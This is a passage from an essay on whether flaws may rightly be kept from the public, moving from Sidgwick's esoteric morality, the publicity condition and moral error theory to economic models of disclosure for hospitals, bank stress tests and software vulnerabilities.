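3. It may be right to do in relative secrecy what it would be wrong to do in front of the world.
4. If one can reasonably expect perfect secrecy, it may be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend even in private.

This is *esoteric morality*, the view that it can be right to keep some moral truths from most people. Sidgwick knew that most people reject it and believe that secrecy cannot make a bad act good. He thought their belief was false but useful. Social disapproval can restrain only the conduct that people find out about, and someone who gets used to hiding things becomes less truthful in general. He concluded that a utilitarian should not disturb the belief, and so "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". If keeping it secret proves too difficult, Sidgwick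 would be content for the public to hear the doctrine and reject it.

He published all this in a book that went through seven editions. That was less of a mistake than it seems, because his own view implies that it is good if most readers are appalled.

If only happiness matters, the argument is hard to fault. But it shows only that secrecy could be right, and Sidgwick doubted that it often is. He thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that secretly breaking a useful rule would do no harm. When a profession relaxed a rule for its own members, he expected that it had usually done so for their convenience and not for the public good. He advised arguing for the exception openly or, more often, making the profession keep the rule. A mayor who cited Sidgwick to justify hiding a report on foul water would be ignoring this advice.

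### Government House

Bernard Williams's essay *The point of view of the universe* (2009, first published in 1982) attacked Sidgwick's theory for opening a gap between justifying a way of life and living it. Williams called the result "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. The phrase suggests officials who decide among themselves what is good for the population and teach people something simpler.

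The complaint goes beyond snobbery to how the theory treats honesty and loyalty. Someone who judges everything from the point of view of the universe has to regard them as ways to produce happiness. A loyal friend does not see her loyalty like that, and could hardly stay loyal if she always did. So the theory has to separate understanding the justification for these attitudes from having them. The separation may be between two classes of people, as in a colony, or between the hours one person spends on theory and the rest of her life.

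In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept that consequentialism implies esoteric morality but deny that this counts against it. As consequentialists, they judge acts by their results, though not necessarily by happiness alone. They give an example for each of Sidgwick's four conclusions, and three of these show how much the cases vary.

The first example concerns charity. They believe that well-off people ought to give the poor everything they can spare. If that demand would make most people give up on ethics, and asking for 10 per cent of their income would raise more money, a consequentialist should publicly ask for 10 per cent. She should give more herself, and tell the truth in private to the rare friend who would live up to it. In another, a general learns that a soldier with two small children has deserted, for which the fixed penalty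 is life imprisonment. Only one or two trusted people know. The general assigns him to duties behind the lines and has the records destroyed. This may be right, even though the army would fight less well if every father knew he could desert.

The last example is a standard objection to consequentialism. A surgeon could let a patient die on the operating table without anyone suspecting her, and use his organs to save four others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that killing him would be right if she could be certain of secrecy. They add that real surgeons never have that certainty, so doctors should be advised, in private as well as in public, never to consider it.

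Only the charity case looks much like withholding a flaw from the public, and even there Singer had set out the demanding standard in a famous 1972 article. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a debate in which Singer asked for roughly 10 per cent. Having read the defence of esoteric morality, Caplan concluded that Singer was almost certainly "feigning moderation for the greater good". Whether or not that is fair, anyone who defends useful concealment gives listeners a reason to discount what he says next. Singer has since said that he would explain his reasoning to people who ask why they should not give more, which would make the 10 per cent closer to a simplification than a secret.

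De Lazari-Radek and Singer also give consequentialists five reasons to be open in most cases. A shared code lets people trust one another. Open discussion exposes mistakes, whereas colonial officials who consult only each other tend to convince themselves that what benefits the empire benefits everyone. Elites easily come to believe that they deserve their privileges. Children have to learn morality, and schools can't easily teach it in secret. Finally, most people would prefer that politicians and doctors not deceive them, and on a theory that values satisfying preferences, deceiving them makes their lives worse even if they never find out. These reasons apply just as well to a health ministry or the board of a bank.

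Brad Hooker, in *Publicity in morality* (2010), replied on behalf of rule-consequentialism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Hooker holds that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, for guiding people's reactions and for justifying oneself to others. The rival theory, he points out, has the odd implication that people could be right to blame and punish someone for doing exactly the right thing, because blaming is itself an act judged by its results.

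Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, built a fuller argument on this. In their later book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that people who follow the best public rules should not normally be blamed, and that people caught breaking them should often face a hostile reaction. But most people think blame belongs with wrongdoing. Hooker argues that if the public rules determine who deserves blame, they also determine what is wrong.

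A consequentialist can answer that this only reports how people ordinarily think, which was never in dispute. Hooker's own theory also leaves room for secrets, because he allows people to break the rules to prevent a disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine an army whose soldiers are too dim to follow any rule except to stay at their posts until ordered to retreat. One genius among them sees that resistance is useless and runs, and a television reporter asks him why. If he explains, the others may start judging for themselves and the country's defence will collapse, so he has to lie to avoid a disaster.

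Hooker answers the general idea of a lone genius by saying that rule-consequentialism is meant for people of broadly similar intelligence. This answer is better than it first appears, because a doctor or regulator who knows of a flaw is usually no wiser than the people who don't. She is better informed, and she can remove that difference by telling them.

In 2020, the philosopher Michael Cholbi looked for an objection to esoteric moral theories that a utilitarian would have to take seriously. An esoteric theory implies that some people should not believe it at all. Cholbi distinguishes this from a theory that only recommends simple rules as short cuts for daily life, because people who follow those rules know the reason for them. He does not think that an esoteric theory contradicts itself, or that it must treat anyone unfairly, since people who know the theory can decline to blame others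 for breaking rules they have never heard of.

Cholbi thinks the problem is how the insiders could know that they are right. Every moral theory places burdens on people, and whether the theory is justified depends partly on how heavy those burdens are. The people who bear them know this best. Someone who has never watched a companion die in combat cannot work out from general principles how heavy a burden that is. The insiders must therefore consult everyone else. They might try to keep the theory secret by asking only about the burdens. He replies that once they have accepted this testimony, they have no good reason to ignore what the same people think of the theory as a whole.

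The last step of the argument is the weak one, because a utilitarian may think people are reliable judges of their own suffering but not of philosophy. The earlier part strengthens Mill's objection to people who know of a flaw but stay silent because they think users are better off unaware.

### What the publicity condition forbids

Kant gave the classic statement of the publicity condition in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He says that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, could not be made public. For example, a large state might want to absorb a small one that divides its territory. If the large state announced this principle, small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant takes the plan's need for secrecy as a sign that it is unjust.

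The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that a maxim may be unjust even if it passes the publicity test, although any maxim that fails is supposed to be unjust. Kant remarks that a ruler with irresistible power can safely announce that he will execute rebels, so a strong tyrant can pass the test where a weak one would fail.

The test also allows some secret acts. Police who plan to raid a mafia's headquarters on Tuesday cannot publish the date, but they can say publicly that they carry out surprise raids. Sometimes an agency may refuse to say whether a document exists, because simply refusing to release it would reveal what it contains. American lawyers call this a Glomar response. The agency can still tell everyone that it answers some requests this way, and the public can debate when it should.

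The test is harder to apply when the holder of a policy can choose how to describe it. Ibsen's mayor could not have published "Hide the state of the water so that visitors keep coming" without defeating the policy, but he would gladly have published "Act in the long-term interest of the town." Kant does not say how general a maxim should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Sidgwick's doctrine might pass if stated as the principle that any means are acceptable when they serve the utilitarian ideal. The test is useful only if the description is specific enough for the people affected to recognise what may happen to them.

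It is also unclear why a plan must be unjust just because publicity would defeat it, since publicity would defeat the police raid too. The legal philosopher David Luban suggests that the failure matters only if it would happen at least partly for morally good reasons. This would excuse the secrecy of the raid, because criminals have no good claim to escape arrest. It would still count against the mayor's plan, which depends on hiding from visitors a good reason to avoid the foul water. The suggestion is less helpful for a bank run, where depositors have every right to make the withdrawals that cause the harm.

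In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied a publicity condition to principles for a whole society. People who choose such principles must assume that everyone will know them and will know that everyone else accepts them. In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (2013), Eggleston distinguishes this demand from two weaker ones. The weakest rules out only a theory that could imply that no one should believe it, while the other rules out a theory that could imply that even one person should not believe it. Sidgwick's theory, which allows for an enlightened few who believe it, can satisfy the weakest version but fails the two stricter ones.

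Eggleston thinks even the weakest version is too demanding. Almost every moral theory requires people to avert disasters, and in some strange emergency the only way to avert one might cause people to stop believing the theory. Cholbi answers that people who accept a theory could decide together to set it aside in an emergency, just as a constitution can allow a president to suspend parts of it. This answer does not cover every case Eggleston could invent, but it fits real emergencies quite well. For example, a central bank can announce years in advance that it may lend secretly to a failing bank for a few weeks.

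Rawls's condition concerns the basic principles of a society, so a hospital could respect it and still conceal a great deal. Sissela Bok's test in *Lying* is more practical. Anyone considering a deception should first look for a truthful alternative. If there is none, she should ask whether she could justify the deception publicly to reasonable people, including those she would deceive. Bok does not trust private conscience here, because liars tend to think well of their own motives and underestimate the harm they do. Consulting colleagues helps, but they may share the same bias. For regular practices, Bok wants an actual public debate beforehand. Citizens might agree to unmarked police cars, for example, and drivers could not then complain that they weren't warned about them.

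Under Bok's test, therefore, an act may be secret only if the policy behind it is public. She wrote the test for lies, but it also works for silence that keeps a false belief alive. A hospital that did not want to report every trivial error could announce this and ask patients' groups which errors it should report. Patients would lose a little of the comfort that silence was meant to protect, since they would know that hearing nothing does not mean nothing went wrong. But the mayor could not announce that the town keeps quiet about its water whenever the repairs are expensive.

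The test is easy to abuse if the person who knows of the flaw only imagines what a reasonable public would accept, because people tend to imagine others agreeing with them. It is also hard to apply when the flaw is in morality. A hospital can announce a policy on minor errors without revealing any particular error, but a group of philosophers could hardly announce that they would keep quiet if they ever found morality to be an illusion, because the announcement itself could unsettle people.

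### If every moral judgment is false

Moral error theorists think morality itself is flawed, because they hold that all moral judgments are false. The best-known defence of the theory is J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie argues that when people say torture is wrong, they mean more than that they dislike it or that their society forbids it. They mean that everyone has a reason not to torture, whatever they want. He then argues that nothing in the world could make such a claim true. Facts that gave everyone such reasons would be utterly unlike anything else we know of, and we would need a special faculty to detect them. He adds that societies seem to disagree about morality more because they live differently than because some people see the moral facts better than others.

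An error theorist about morality resembles an atheist who denies that blasphemy is a sin. The atheist denies it because he thinks there are no sins at all, not because he thinks God permits blasphemy. Likewise, the error theorist thinks there are no moral wrongs.

If Mackie is right, the decision about what to do next cannot rest on a moral duty. Philosophers have proposed several courses, so they usually ask instead which would best serve the things people want, such as safety, company and help in trouble.

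Richard Garner, an American philosopher, would abolish moral talk. He thinks it makes quarrels harder to settle, because each side believes the other is wrong as a matter of fact, and that it helps powerful people present their interests as other people's obligations. Without it, people would still have compassion and could say what they want and why. Abolition can't work until people are told that morality is flawed, so it requires no concealment. But it probably wouldn't last. Someone who sees a man kicking a dog sees it as wrong, not just as something she dislikes, and would likely go back to saying so. People would also lose whatever help morality gives them in keeping agreements and resisting temptation.

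Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), suggests keeping that help by treating morality as a useful fiction. He compares it to an exercise routine. A man who wants to be fit tells himself that he must do fifty sit-ups. He knows that forty-nine would do just as well, but if he lets himself think about this, he will soon be doing twenty. In the same way, people could immerse themselves in the thought that stealing is wrong without believing it, and admit that they don't believe it whenever someone seriously asked. Everybody could know that morality was a fiction, so again nobody would have to hide anything. But the fiction is harder to maintain when acting morally requires a large sacrifice. A woman who stands to lose her house by keeping a promise has a strong motive to remember that the duty is only make-believe.

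Jonas Olson, in *Moral Error Theory* (2014), prefers to keep real moral belief. An error theorist can accept the theory in the seminar room and still believe, everywhere else, that stealing is wrong. Similarly, a man may know that a charming friend is a liar and still believe his stories over dinner. Olson's proposal requires a person to keep her attention away from something she knows, though not to deceive others. This is Williams's divided life again, now within one person. The proposal should work well enough for everyday honesty, but it may fail in difficult decisions, such as whether to stop treating a dying relative, when people think hardest about what their values rest on.

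Others would replace moral judgments with something similar that contains no error. Matt Lutz (2014) defends the general strategy. Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge (2013) propose a version in which people use moral words to express attitudes such as approval and disapproval, and stop trying to describe moral facts. "Cruelty is wrong" would then be neither a false belief nor a pretence. People would have to understand the change to make it, so it could not be made secretly, and they would have no falsehood to protect afterwards. In that respect it is the most stable of the proposals. However, moral words used this way might influence people less. A bully may not care that others disapprove of him, though he might have cared if he thought he was in the wrong.

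The remaining option, which philosophers call *propagandism*, is to let the public go on believing in morality while the theorists know the belief is false. It is the only one of these proposals that requires some people to keep the truth from others. It resembles Sidgwick's arrangement but is harder to defend, because his enlightened few believed in a true morality that obliged them to use their secret for everyone's benefit. Error theorists who kept a secret like this would not believe they were obliged to do anything. They might be kind, but the public would depend entirely on their kindness and could not check on it without learning the secret.

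Propagandism also comes too late. Mackie's book has been in print since 1977 and universities teach it to undergraduates, which is good evidence that error theorists cannot keep the theory to themselves. The book has had no obvious effect on public order, but this is only weak evidence that the truth would be harmless, because few people have read the book and many of those who have were not convinced.

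Philosophers who believe that morality is an illusion have a further reason not to try to hide this from the public, which is that they may be mistaken. Stockmann had a chemist's report to support his claim, whereas they have an argument that most other philosophers reject. They can find out whether it is sound only by letting those philosophers attack it.

### Smilansky on free will

The philosopher Saul Smilansky defends a comforting falsehood about free will, a narrower subject than morality as a whole. In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000) he argues that nobody has free will in the deepest sense, which would require people to be the ultimate source of what they choose, because their choices come from characters they did not choose. He grants that there is still an important difference between a thief and someone who hands over money at gunpoint, and that a decent society has to respect it.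 But he thinks this difference is too shallow to make the thief ultimately deserve to suffer. Most people assume that it goes deeper, which Smilansky considers a fortunate mistake.

Smilansky gives several reasons. If officials came to believe that even the guilty do not ultimately deserve punishment, they might find it easier to punish an innocent person when that was useful. Someone tempted to do wrong might resist less if she knew she could later say, truthfully, that she could not ultimately help it. People might also take less pride in their achievements and feel less remorse for the harm they do. Smilansky would mostly leave the existing illusion alone, much as Frederick the Great wanted to do with old superstitions, rather than start a campaign of lies.

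Derk Pereboom agrees that people lack this deep kind of free will, but argues in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) that they can live well without believing in it. On his view, a state may detain a dangerous man for the same reason that it may quarantine someone with a dangerous disease. This gives the state no reason to make him suffer and some reason to treat him well. A person who has hurt a friend can still be sorry and resolve to change. However, a state that detains people because they are dangerous may be tempted to detain them before they have done anything. Pereboom would limit this with the rule that the state should do no more harm than safety requires, though a worried government might interpret the rule too loosely.

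Another reply is that the illusion hurts people. Thomas Nadelhoffer argues that belief in free will encourages vengeance and harsh punishment, and that philosophers should help to dispel it. If he is right, prisoners suffer partly because other people keep a comforting belief. The case of Bostrom's dying mother is quite different, because her false belief would have harmed nobody else.

Many philosophers deny that there is an illusion to protect. On their view, a person acts freely if she acts on her own reasons and nobody forces her, and responsibility requires nothing more. If so, Smilansky has not found a flaw in the system, and telling people that he has could upset them needlessly.

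Even if he has found one, a policy of leaving the illusion alone may be impossible to carry out. Many teenagers work out for themselves that nobody chooses their own character, and most of them go on feeling free and blaming other people. This suggests that belief in free will is tough enough to need little protection. Even if it is fragile, philosophers can't save it by staying silent, because lawyers, novelists and neuroscientists raise the same doubts. Smilansky's fear that people would behave worse without the belief can be tested, and psychologists have done so by weakening people's belief in free will and then giving them a chance to cheat.

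## Formal models of when disclosure helps and when it harms

Sidgwick would have had someone who knows about a flaw add up the likely effects of telling people and compare them with those of keeping quiet. In a simple case this takes a few lines of arithmetic. Economists, mostly in work on banks and software, have also asked what users would conclude from silence and how other people would respond to the news.

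### Adding up the costs

Suppose a hospital discovers that it may have used badly cleaned instruments on any of 10,000 patients, and expects that one of them has caught an infection (all figures here are invented). If the hospital writes to everyone, doctors can treat the infected patient early, a gain of 5 units on a common scale of benefit and harm. But the letter will frighten people, and the hospital puts their anxiety at 10 units of harm in total. By this estimate, telling them does more harm than good, so silence looks better.

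The patients may find out later, though. Suppose they would then trust the hospital less, and some would avoid treatment they need, at a cost of 50 units. If the probability of discovery is *p*, silence costs 5 units in lost treatment plus 50*p* in expected loss of trust, while telling costs 10. The hospital should therefore tell if

5 + 50*p* > 10, which means *p* > 0.1.

More generally, telling is better whenever *p* is greater than (*A* − *G*)/*T*, where *G* is the gain from telling, *A* is the anxiety and *T* is the loss of trust. A loss of trust of 20 units would raise the threshold from 10 per cent to 25 per cent, and a loss of 500 would lower it to 1 per cent. When the gain is larger than the anxiety, the hospital should tell its patients even if they would never find out otherwise.

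The decision in this example depends on the loss of trust, and the hospital has to guess both how large that loss would be and how likely it is. An administrator could reverse the decision by changing the probability from 12 per cent to 8, and nobody could easily show that either figure was wrong.

Assessing each flaw separately can also be misleading. The hospital might have ten secrets like this one, each with a 5 per cent chance of coming out. If it weighs them one at a time, it will choose silence every time. But if a journalist who uncovers one secret would then find the rest, the chance that they all come out is about 40 per cent. If the losses of trust add up, the expected loss from silence is then 25 units per secret, and the hospital should have disclosed all ten.

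Simple addition also ignores how the harm is distributed. Each patient's anxiety comes to a thousandth of a unit, while the infected patient loses 5 units, and many people would deny that thousands of brief worries can outweigh one serious illness. The sum also omits the patients' claim to make decisions based on true information and the trust the hospital might lose by confessing.

The hospital may have better options than writing to everyone or to no one. If records show that the suspect instruments were used on only 500 patients, a letter to those 500 keeps the whole gain and, at the same rate of worry, causes only half a unit of anxiety. The hospital should then send the letter, whatever the chance of discovery.

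The anxiety is a fixed number in this example, but in reality it depends on what patients infer from the hospital's behaviour. A letter will alarm them more if they know the hospital writes only about grave errors, and not getting one won't reassure them if they know it never writes.

### Information that destroys insurance

An accurate public announcement can make a whole community worse off even when nobody panics or misunderstands it, as Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information*.

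Suppose one farmer's land yields 200 sacks of corn in a wet year and none in a dry year, while his neighbour's does the opposite. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Neither wants to risk starving, so in spring they plan to sign an agreement to split the harvest, which would guarantee each of them 100 sacks. If a perfectly reliable forecaster announces a wet year before they sign, the first farmer no longer has any reason to share, so he gets 200 sacks and his neighbour gets none. Before the forecast, neither farmer knows which of them it would ruin, so both would pay the forecaster to keep quiet.

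Hirshleifer concluded that a community of cautious people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded. Economists call the harm from such early disclosure the Hirshleifer effect. Medical insurance depends on the same ignorance, because healthy people would not join if everyone already knew who would fall ill.

The forecast does harm only if it arrives before the farmers have signed, and Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people have already made their arrangements when news arrives. The argument also assumes that nobody can use the news to produce more. If the farmers could still change what they planted, a forecast might be worth more to them than the insurance they lost. The Hirshleifer effect is therefore a reason for silence mainly about flaws that nobody can act on, which excludes the flaw Ibsen's mayor wanted to hide.

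When only a few people know a secret, they can profit at the expense of others. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, everyone owns a claim to 200 units of corn in one possible future and a claim to 80 units in the other. A person who secretly learns that the first future is coming can sell his claim to the 80 units, which he knows is worthless, at the old price and buy more claims on the first future. He ends up with 333 units instead of 200, and the extra corn comes from the people who traded with him. If everyone hears the news at once, prices change immediately and nobody gains. A regulator who keeps a bank's weakness from the public should therefore worry about who else knows, because insiders can withdraw first.

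### How much to say about weak banks

Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have regularly run stress tests, which estimate how each bank would fare in a severe downturn. In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2018) asked how much of the results a regulator should publish.

In their model, a bank suffers a loss if its cash falls below a critical level. It owns an asset whose final value is uncertain, and it can protect itself by selling the asset for what buyers expect it to be worth. Without information from the regulator, buyers cannot tell strong banks from weak ones, so they pay every bank the average. If the average is above the critical level, every bank can protect itself and the regulator need not say anything. Publishing all the results would only stop weak banks from selling at a safe price. If the average is below the critical level, no bank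 can protect itself unless the regulator reveals something.

In a simplified version with depositors and invented figures, there are ten banks. Good banks are worth 100 and bad ones 40, and depositors leave their money in a bank if its expected value is at least 90. They know how many banks are bad but not which ones.

| Bad banks in ten | What the regulator does | Expected value of an unnamed bank | Depositors at unnamed banks |
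|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names none | 94 | Stay |
| 3 | Names none | 82 | Leave |
| 3 | Names one | 86.7 | Leave |
| 3 | Names two | 92.5 | Stay |
| 3 | Names all three | 100 | Stay |

Each good bank is worth 10 more than depositors require, and each bad bank 50 less. If one of ten banks is bad, the nine good ones have 90 to spare, enough to cover the shortfall. If three are bad, the seven good ones have only 70 to spare, enough to cover one bad bank but not two. The regulator therefore names two bad banks and leaves the third unnamed, so it and the seven good banks keep their depositors. With a thousand banks in the same proportions, the regulator could leave 140 of the 300 bad banks unnamed, bringing the average value of the unnamed group to exactly the 90 that depositors require.

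This partial disclosure doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief, since depositors at the eight unnamed banks know that one of them is bad. In Goldstein and Leitner's model the regulator also announces its rule before it examines any bank, so the policy can meet the publicity condition. But it still treats people unequally. The two named banks may lose their depositors, even though they are no worse than the bad bank that isn't named. Bankers complained of this danger in 1932, when the names of banks borrowing from the US government became public. The customers of the third bad bank might have moved their money if they had known.

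Depending on the risks, the regulator may do best to protect the weakest banks and expose those in the middle. Goldstein and Leitner compare how likely a bank is to fall short on its own with how much of the strong banks' surplus it would use up. The weakest banks need help most but also use up the most surplus.

Public money can also hide which banks are weak. Goldstein and Leitner imagine a strong bank worth 1.2, a weak one worth 0.4 and a rescue fund of 0.4, where each bank needs to raise 1. If the government gives the whole fund to the weak bank, investors learn which bank is weak and value it at 0.8. If it splits the fund equally, the banks are worth 1.4 and 0.6, but investors cannot tell them apart, so both can raise 1. The US government did something like this in 2008, when it put capital into nine large banks of differing strength. Ben Bernanke, who then chaired the Federal Reserve,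 later told auditors that this was partly to avoid marking any of them as weak.

The case for some disclosure in bad times depends on banks having a critical level. If banks disliked risk but had no point at which they suddenly lost a great deal, and did not know their own strength, silence would be best in bad times too. The depositors in the table respond just as abruptly, staying at 90 and leaving at 89.

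The history of American banking suggests that the danger to good banks is smaller than the table implies. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used newspapers to identify 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Depositors did run on strong banks, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but these banks usually survived by demonstrating their strength, getting help from other banks, or temporarily stopping withdrawals. Runs usually ended in failure only when the bank was already in poor condition. A regulator who hides one bank's weakness to protect good banks may therefore be protecting banks that could have survived anyway.

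The other important assumption is that the regulator keeps to its rule. Suppose it names two banks and says only one bad bank remains, but depositors suspect there are two. They will value the unnamed banks at 85 and leave. The regulator has a motive to understate the problem, since a favourable score helps a bank only if people believe it. Goldstein and Leitner call the assumption crucial in their basic model, although they describe a case in which lying would backfire. If banks insure one another and the regulator lets in too many weak ones, the group will not have enough money to pay what it promised, and all its members could fail.

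The Smith School of Business's *Stress Tests* explains a related problem for general readers. It may be sensible for a regulator to withhold details about individual banks in good times and publish them in a crisis. But once people understand this policy, they will take publication as a sign of a crisis, so the regulator is tempted to withhold the details when they would help most.

American practice fits the rule loosely. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?* (2014), the Federal Reserve published test results for individual banks in 2009 but gave less detail two years later. Examiners' confidential ratings go only to a bank's senior managers. The benefit of the 2009 disclosure is hard to judge because the government had also promised capital to tested banks that could not raise it privately.

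Publication may cause other harms that the depositor example leaves out, none of which depends on users being irrational. Goldstein and Sapra (2013) warn in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* that banks may make worse decisions in order to look good on the test, and that investors may react too strongly to a single public result. Traders may also do less research of their own, and regulators would then learn less from market prices.

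### Why silence can fail by itself

The depositors in the table know nothing about a bank except what the regulator tells them. If banks can prove their own strength, the strong ones have a reason to do so, even when this harms the others.

Suppose there are equal numbers of banks worth 100, 80, 60 and 40, and each can publish proof of its value at no cost. If none does, depositors value every bank at the average, 70. The banks worth 100 gain by publishing, so they do. The average of the silent banks then falls to 60, so the banks worth 80 gain by publishing too. The average falls to 50, and the banks worth 60 follow. Only the banks worth 40 are still silent, so depositors can infer their value as well.

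Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, and it was surprising because earlier work had suggested that markets break down when sellers know more than buyers. Here buyers learn everything without a law requiring disclosure, though they do need a law against fraud. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that sellers of good products must be able to say something that sellers of bad ones cannot truthfully copy. If a bank worth 40 could publish a forged certificate, buyers would learn nothing from certificates.

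Keeping quiet may therefore fail to spare users distress. If every rival resort published a yearly analysis of its water, visitors would draw their own conclusions about a resort that didn't, and might fear something worse than the truth.

This argument depends on users knowing that the holder is informed. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers are often reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the company's share price but not its future earnings. He argued that investors cannot always tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

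The effect can be large. Suppose only half of the banks in the last example have evidence of their own value. The banks that can prove they are worth 100 or 80 publish the proof, while those that know they are worth 60 or 40 stay silent, and depositors can't tell them apart from the banks that know nothing. Depositors therefore value every silent bank at about 63. A bank that knows it is worth 40 gains 23, and each bank that knows nothing loses about 7, because depositors would otherwise value it at the average of 70.

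Ibsen's mayor is in the position of a bank that knows it is worth 40. Visitors don't know that a chemist has tested the water, so they infer nothing from the town's silence. If the newspaper reported only that a test existed, the town would find it much harder to stay silent. A holder in this position also has a motive not to investigate, or to investigate quietly, since people can't withhold results they never obtained. Requiring holders to say which tests they have carried out can therefore be useful even if they don't have to publish the results.

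The cost of proof can also stop the unravelling. If a certificate costs 15, the bank worth 100 still gains by buying one, and so does the bank worth 80 once the average value of the silent banks has fallen to 60. The average then falls to 50, and the bank worth 60 stays silent because it would keep only 45 after paying for a certificate. If depositors had assumed from the start that any silent bank was worth 40, the bank worth 60 would have bought a certificate too.

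Recent models reach different conclusions about how far costs prevent full disclosure because they make different assumptions about what people are hiding. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models certificates that show how recent a piece of information is. It finds that any positive cost rules out full disclosure, because the difference in value between old and slightly older information eventually becomes smaller than the fee. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) let the cost vary and assume that only the holder of the information knows the cost. They find that full disclosure can survive positive costs, especially when extreme outcomes are fairly common. For a hospital or a regulator, the cost would include lawsuits and lost business as well as the price of a certificate, and users can seldom tell how large it is.

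Doubt about what the holder knows can also undermine partial disclosure. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models someone who runs a public test but may then run more tests in private and reveal only the convenient results. If the audience doesn't know how many more tests are possible, it trusts the public one less. The tester can end up worse off than if they could have promised to run no more. A regulator that has named two bad banks faces the same suspicion, because depositors will wonder what its inspectors have found since then.

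A holder of evidence can also delay disclosing it. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) models a holder who obtains one piece of evidence about something that may later improve or get worse, and who wants users to think well of it. If the evidence carries a reliable date, the holder releases good news immediately and bad news only once it is too old to lower users' opinion of the current state.

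For example, suppose that faults last one year on average and that a sound system stays sound for four. Without an inspection, users would think it 80 per cent likely that the system is sound. Learning that it failed an inspection today would reduce that to zero, but learning that it failed one two years ago would reduce it only to 73 per cent. Releasing old bad news therefore lowers users' confidence much less, but it is also much less useful to the people who relied on the system during those two years.

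Without reliable dates, an impatient holder may withhold bad news for much longer and release it in occasional bursts. Kolb and Zhou find that if the fault is permanent, the holder never gains by revealing it, with or without dates. These results assume that the holder cares only about users' opinion and that users have no other source of news. The baths fit this model quite well, since the pipes will not mend themselves and the mayor controls the repair. He would have no reason to publish the chemist's report until somebody pressured him.

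### How a deadline speeds up repair

Coordinated disclosure with a fixed deadline is one way to put pressure on a software company. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how this affects the company. An outside body acting in the public interest chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, and the company decides when to release a patch, a small update that repairs the flaw.

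An example with invented figures shows the mechanism. Suppose that repairing a flaw in *t* weeks costs the company 100/*t*, so a faster repair is more expensive. While the flaw is secret, a few attackers find it anyway and do 4 units of damage to customers each week. Once the flaw is public, the damage rises to 100 units a week until the company releases the patch. The company compensates customers for a quarter of their losses.

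| When the flaw becomes public | Weeks to repair | Cost of repair | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| After five weeks | 5 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| At once | 2 | 50 | 200 | 250 |

Left alone, the company takes ten weeks to repair the flaw, because it counts only a quarter of the damage that waiting causes. If it counted all of it, it would take five. A five-week deadline also gets the repair done in five weeks, since each week of delay after publication would cost the company 25 units in compensation and save it less than 4 on the repair. Immediate publication makes the company work fastest, but attackers know about the flaw throughout the two-week repair.

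Arora and colleagues show that a company usually fixes flaws more slowly than is best for everyone, and that a shorter period of secrecy can correct this. They also find that giving the company more time does not always produce a better patch. If some customers can protect themselves before the patch arrives, for instance by switching off a feature, the outside body can set an earlier disclosure date, but this may leave customers who cannot protect themselves worse off.

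A deadline works only if the maker has something to lose. If the company in the example bore none of its customers' losses, it would have no reason to hurry, and publication would only help the attackers. Some suppliers are close to this position, such as the sole provider of a system that a government office cannot easily replace.

The maker also has to believe the threat of disclosure. Stockmann's arrangement with the newspaper was a crude deadline, and it failed once the mayor won over the editor. The threat would have been stronger if a newspaper in another town had had a copy of his report too.

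The attackers in this example don't choose what to do, and a model in which they do leads to a more cautious conclusion. In Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a company discloses a flaw by releasing an update, customers decide whether installing it is worth the trouble, and a hacker decides whether to search for unknown flaws. Disclosure can be the best policy only if searching takes little effort, because the hacker would then probably have found a way in anyway and the announcement gives away little. If searching takes a lot of effort, the announcement may give the hacker an attack he would not otherwise have had, which would harm customers who haven't installed the update.

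Keeping a flaw secret helps only while attackers are slower than the people repairing it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the company must be able to repair it before they find it, and customers must have time to install the patch before attackers work out from it what was wrong. AI systems now make all three conditions harder to meet because they let anyone search for flaws with little effort. The time needed to turn a patch into an attack has also fallen from days or weeks to hours.

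In the invented example, suppose attackers find the flaw as soon as the company does, so customers lose 100 units a week whether or not it is public. The company will then finish the repair in two weeks whatever the deadline, because secrecy no longer reduces the compensation it owes. Landolt and colleagues suggest giving defenders the newest AI models before attackers can get them, which would restore some of the lost head start. Customers would still be exposed for the two weeks. They could shorten that time by switching the software off, but only if someone had told them it was flawed.

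## Experiments on trust and on harm from knowing

The hospital in the invented example had to guess how much trust it would lose and how badly its letter would upset patients. Researchers have tried to measure effects like these by telling some people about a flaw, telling others something different or nothing, and comparing the groups. Most of this work concerns vaccines, medicines and psychology itself.

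### Openness and vague reassurance

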